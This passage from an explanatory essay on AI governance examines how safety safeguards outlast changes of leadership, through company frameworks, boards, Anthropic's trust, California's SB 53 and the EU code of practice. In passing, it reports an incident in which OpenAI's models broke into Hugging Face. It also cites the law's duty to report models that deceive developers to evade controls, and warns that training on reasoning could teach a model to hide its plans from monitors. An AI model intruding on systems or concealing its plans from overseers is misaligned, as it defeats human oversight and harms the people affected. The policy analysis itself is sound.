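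One reason was what researchers call the atrophy of vigilance. The National Research Council illustrates it with the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that caused a huge oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. More than 8,000 tankers had used the port over more than a decade without a catastrophe. On the night of the accident, a third mate was controlling the ship, and the Coast Guard staff on duty weren't watching the radar they still had after earlier budget cuts.

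Laws can weaken too, because Congress can repeal or amend them. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 was a carefully negotiated compromise, but Congress made two major changes to it within ten years, both through late additions to other legislation. One abandoned the agreed process for choosing a second waste repository and made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the preferred site for the first. The other ended Nevada's guaranteed federal funding for its own research on the site, which weakened the state's oversight of the project.

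The committee mainly advised depending less on future vigilance. It preferred removing contamination to containing it, and either of these to restrictions that people must keep enforcing. Where restrictions were unavoidable, it wanted several organisations to share responsibility, money set aside in advance, and sites that stayed visible, perhaps as nuclear historic parks. It also recommended reviewing decisions on a regular schedule, though it doubted that the reviews would always be prompt or thorough, given the government's record with similar ones.

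AI developers can apply the same order of preference. A company that doesn't want its model to explain how to make dangerous pathogens might exclude detailed instructions from the training data, or train on them and then filter the model's answers. A later lead can switch off a filter in minutes, but would have to train the model further to add the missing information. The comparison has limits, since a capable model may infer some of what was excluded.

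### Promises inside a company

A safety framework binds a new lead only until the company changes it. Rost points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. He rates the accountability of voluntary frameworks as "failing", the lowest of his four grades, though this is one analyst's judgment.

A board can provide a check that the technical lead doesn't control. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep its Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit parent and to preserve the committee's power to halt a model's release. OpenAI's management therefore can't simply abolish the committee.

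Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would gain in stages the power to elect a majority of its board. The trustees choose their own successors. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, changes to the policy also needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first.

Most changes to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without them. Anthropic said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would by then have more experience and less need to experiment. This is a thoughtful way to let stockholders correct early mistakes, but it gives the final say to investors, who may lose money if the trust is cautious.

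In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the trust did not prevent it. The trustees may have agreed with the change, so this doesn't show that the trust failed. They can influence who runs the company, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular safeguard will survive.

### Legal duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gave company frameworks legal force from January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

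The company still writes the framework and can weaken it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so the company is the first to judge whether a change needs explaining. No official has to approve the explanation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

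The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to reassess their frameworks at least once a year and to explain how and why they made each update in a changelog. They must give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

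Whistleblower protection helps outsiders learn about changes that a company hasn't announced. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report.

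These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. The act does not mention former employees, so it does not clearly protect a technical lead who has left, even though that person may know best why a safeguard existed.

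| Device | Who can change it | How | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Management or the board | The company's own procedure | Staff, and the public if the company publishes the change |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, within its agreements with two states | A board decision, and possibly new agreements | Committee members and, if they learn of it, the attorneys general |
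| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees with the board or stockholders, or a large majority of stockholders alone | An amendment to the trust's terms | Trustees and stockholders |
| SB 53, including its whistleblower rules | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding it | A new law | Legislators, companies and advocacy groups |
| EU code of practice | The EU can revise it, and a company can withdraw | A new version, or notice of withdrawal | The AI Office and the other signatories |

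Like the nuclear waste act, American state laws are vulnerable to Congress, which can override them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes replacing differing state rules with a single federal framework as a stated goal of the US government. Until that happens, state laws provide some of the overlap that the waste-site committee wanted. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, so California could repeal its law without ending all state oversight.

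### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026, Fortune reported on an early dispute over SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, such a dispute could end in court, whereas before it could only have damaged the company's reputation.

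That month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation he described concerned sexual images made without people's consent, so it doesn't show how he would enforce a safety framework.

California said that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to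 provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A serious break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require companies to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once opposed the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

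### Dropping a safeguard, step by step

Suppose a new technical lead takes over the invented AI laboratory whose decision record forbids using a model's written reasoning as a training reward. The lead wants to penalise any reasoning about cheating because this would quickly reduce alerts. The laboratory is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has signed the EU code. Its published framework includes the rule, and its board has a safety committee that can halt releases.

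1. The head of monitoring, who owns the decision record, objects that the model may learn to hide its plans. The lead can overrule this objection but can't start the new training yet, because breaking the published framework would expose the company to a penalty.
2. On Monday 1 March 2027, the board considers an amendment to the framework. If directors read the decision record, they will see the same warning. They can still refuse.
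3. Suppose they approve the amendment. The lead can begin the new training on 2 March.
4. By 8 March, the company must send the EU's AI Office the new framework and a changelog.
5. By 31 March, it must publish the framework and a justification under SB 53, assuming that the change is material.
6. Before releasing the model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in a public report. The safety committee can still halt the release.

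The head of monitoring can also go to the attorney general. But the company has followed the law, so this person would need reasonable cause to believe that the change created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which is much harder to show than a broken promise.

Only the board could have stopped the new training before it began. The public might learn of it four weeks later from a sentence saying that the company now trains its models not to plan harmful actions. Many readers would see this as an improvement. An outside researcher would probably see the problem, and might persuade the committee to ask for more tests before the release.

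If the rule had appeared only in the internal record, the lead could have skipped steps 2, 4 and 5. A technical lead who wants a constraint to survive therefore has a good reason to put it in the published framework. But companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the attorney general can enforce each specific promise.

### The cost of binding successors

A rule that a successor can't change also preserves its author's mistakes. This is a particular danger with AI, because the first people to write the rules know the least about the systems the rules will later cover. If a law passed in 2023 had frozen the companies' frameworks, Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause, but it would also have had to keep relying on tests that turned out to be ambiguous. OpenAI would have kept its promise of independent audits, along with a method of judging safeguards that it later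 found to be flawed.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma for governments in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. They support SB 53 largely because the law makes companies produce evidence that can improve later rules.

The act could become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because its framework duties would not cover those models. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This makes it harder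 for a new attorney general to weaken the definitions, but it also slows corrections.

A calculation shows when it makes sense to forbid a change. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and has an 80% chance of being unnecessary. If it is necessary, dropping it will cause $100 million of harm.

| Policy for the first year | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Forbid the change | 80% × $10 million = $8 million |
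| Let the new lead drop the safeguard | 20% × $100 million = $20 million |
| Review for three months; reviewers recognise a necessary safeguard half the time | $2 million for the delay + $10 million for mistakes = $12 million |
| Review for three months; reviewers recognise it nine times in ten | $2 million for the delay + $2 million for mistakes = $4 million |

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers always approve the removal of an unnecessary safeguard. It still shows why forbidding a change can be reasonable even when the rule is probably mistaken, if removing a needed safeguard would be much worse than keeping an unnecessary one. It also shows that a review is better than a ban only if the reviewers are good. If the possible harm were $10 million instead of $100 million, letting the lead decide would cost only $2 million, less than any of the alternatives.

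Requirements to give notice or reasons are less restrictive than a ban, but they depend even more on the people who receive them. With notice, watchers learn that something has changed. If the new lead must also publish a reason, watchers can dispute it, and the lead may have to find out what the safeguard was for. Neither requirement helps much if nobody with the necessary expertise reads what is sent, which is why La Porte wanted watchers to have money and access.

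SB 53 and the EU code both require a company to give reasons, but neither makes it wait for a response before changing its training. A company could add a delay itself, for example by letting stricter safeguards take effect at once and looser ones only 60 days after publication. Aircraft carriers have a similar rule, which lets any sailor stop a landing but not order a riskier one. Deciding which changes are looser would be difficult. The new lead in the example would say that penalising bad plans makes the model safer, so someone outside the lead's control, such as the head of monitoring, would need the power to start the 60-day wait.

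The waste-site committee accepted that greater stability can mean less flexibility, and its answer was to reconsider decisions routinely instead of waiting for a crisis. A technical lead can do this by adding a review date to each safeguard's decision record, next to the retirement condition. The successor can then correct a mistake without first having to argue for reopening the decision. If the review doesn't happen, the safeguard should stay in force, because otherwise a busy new lead could remove it simply by missing the review.
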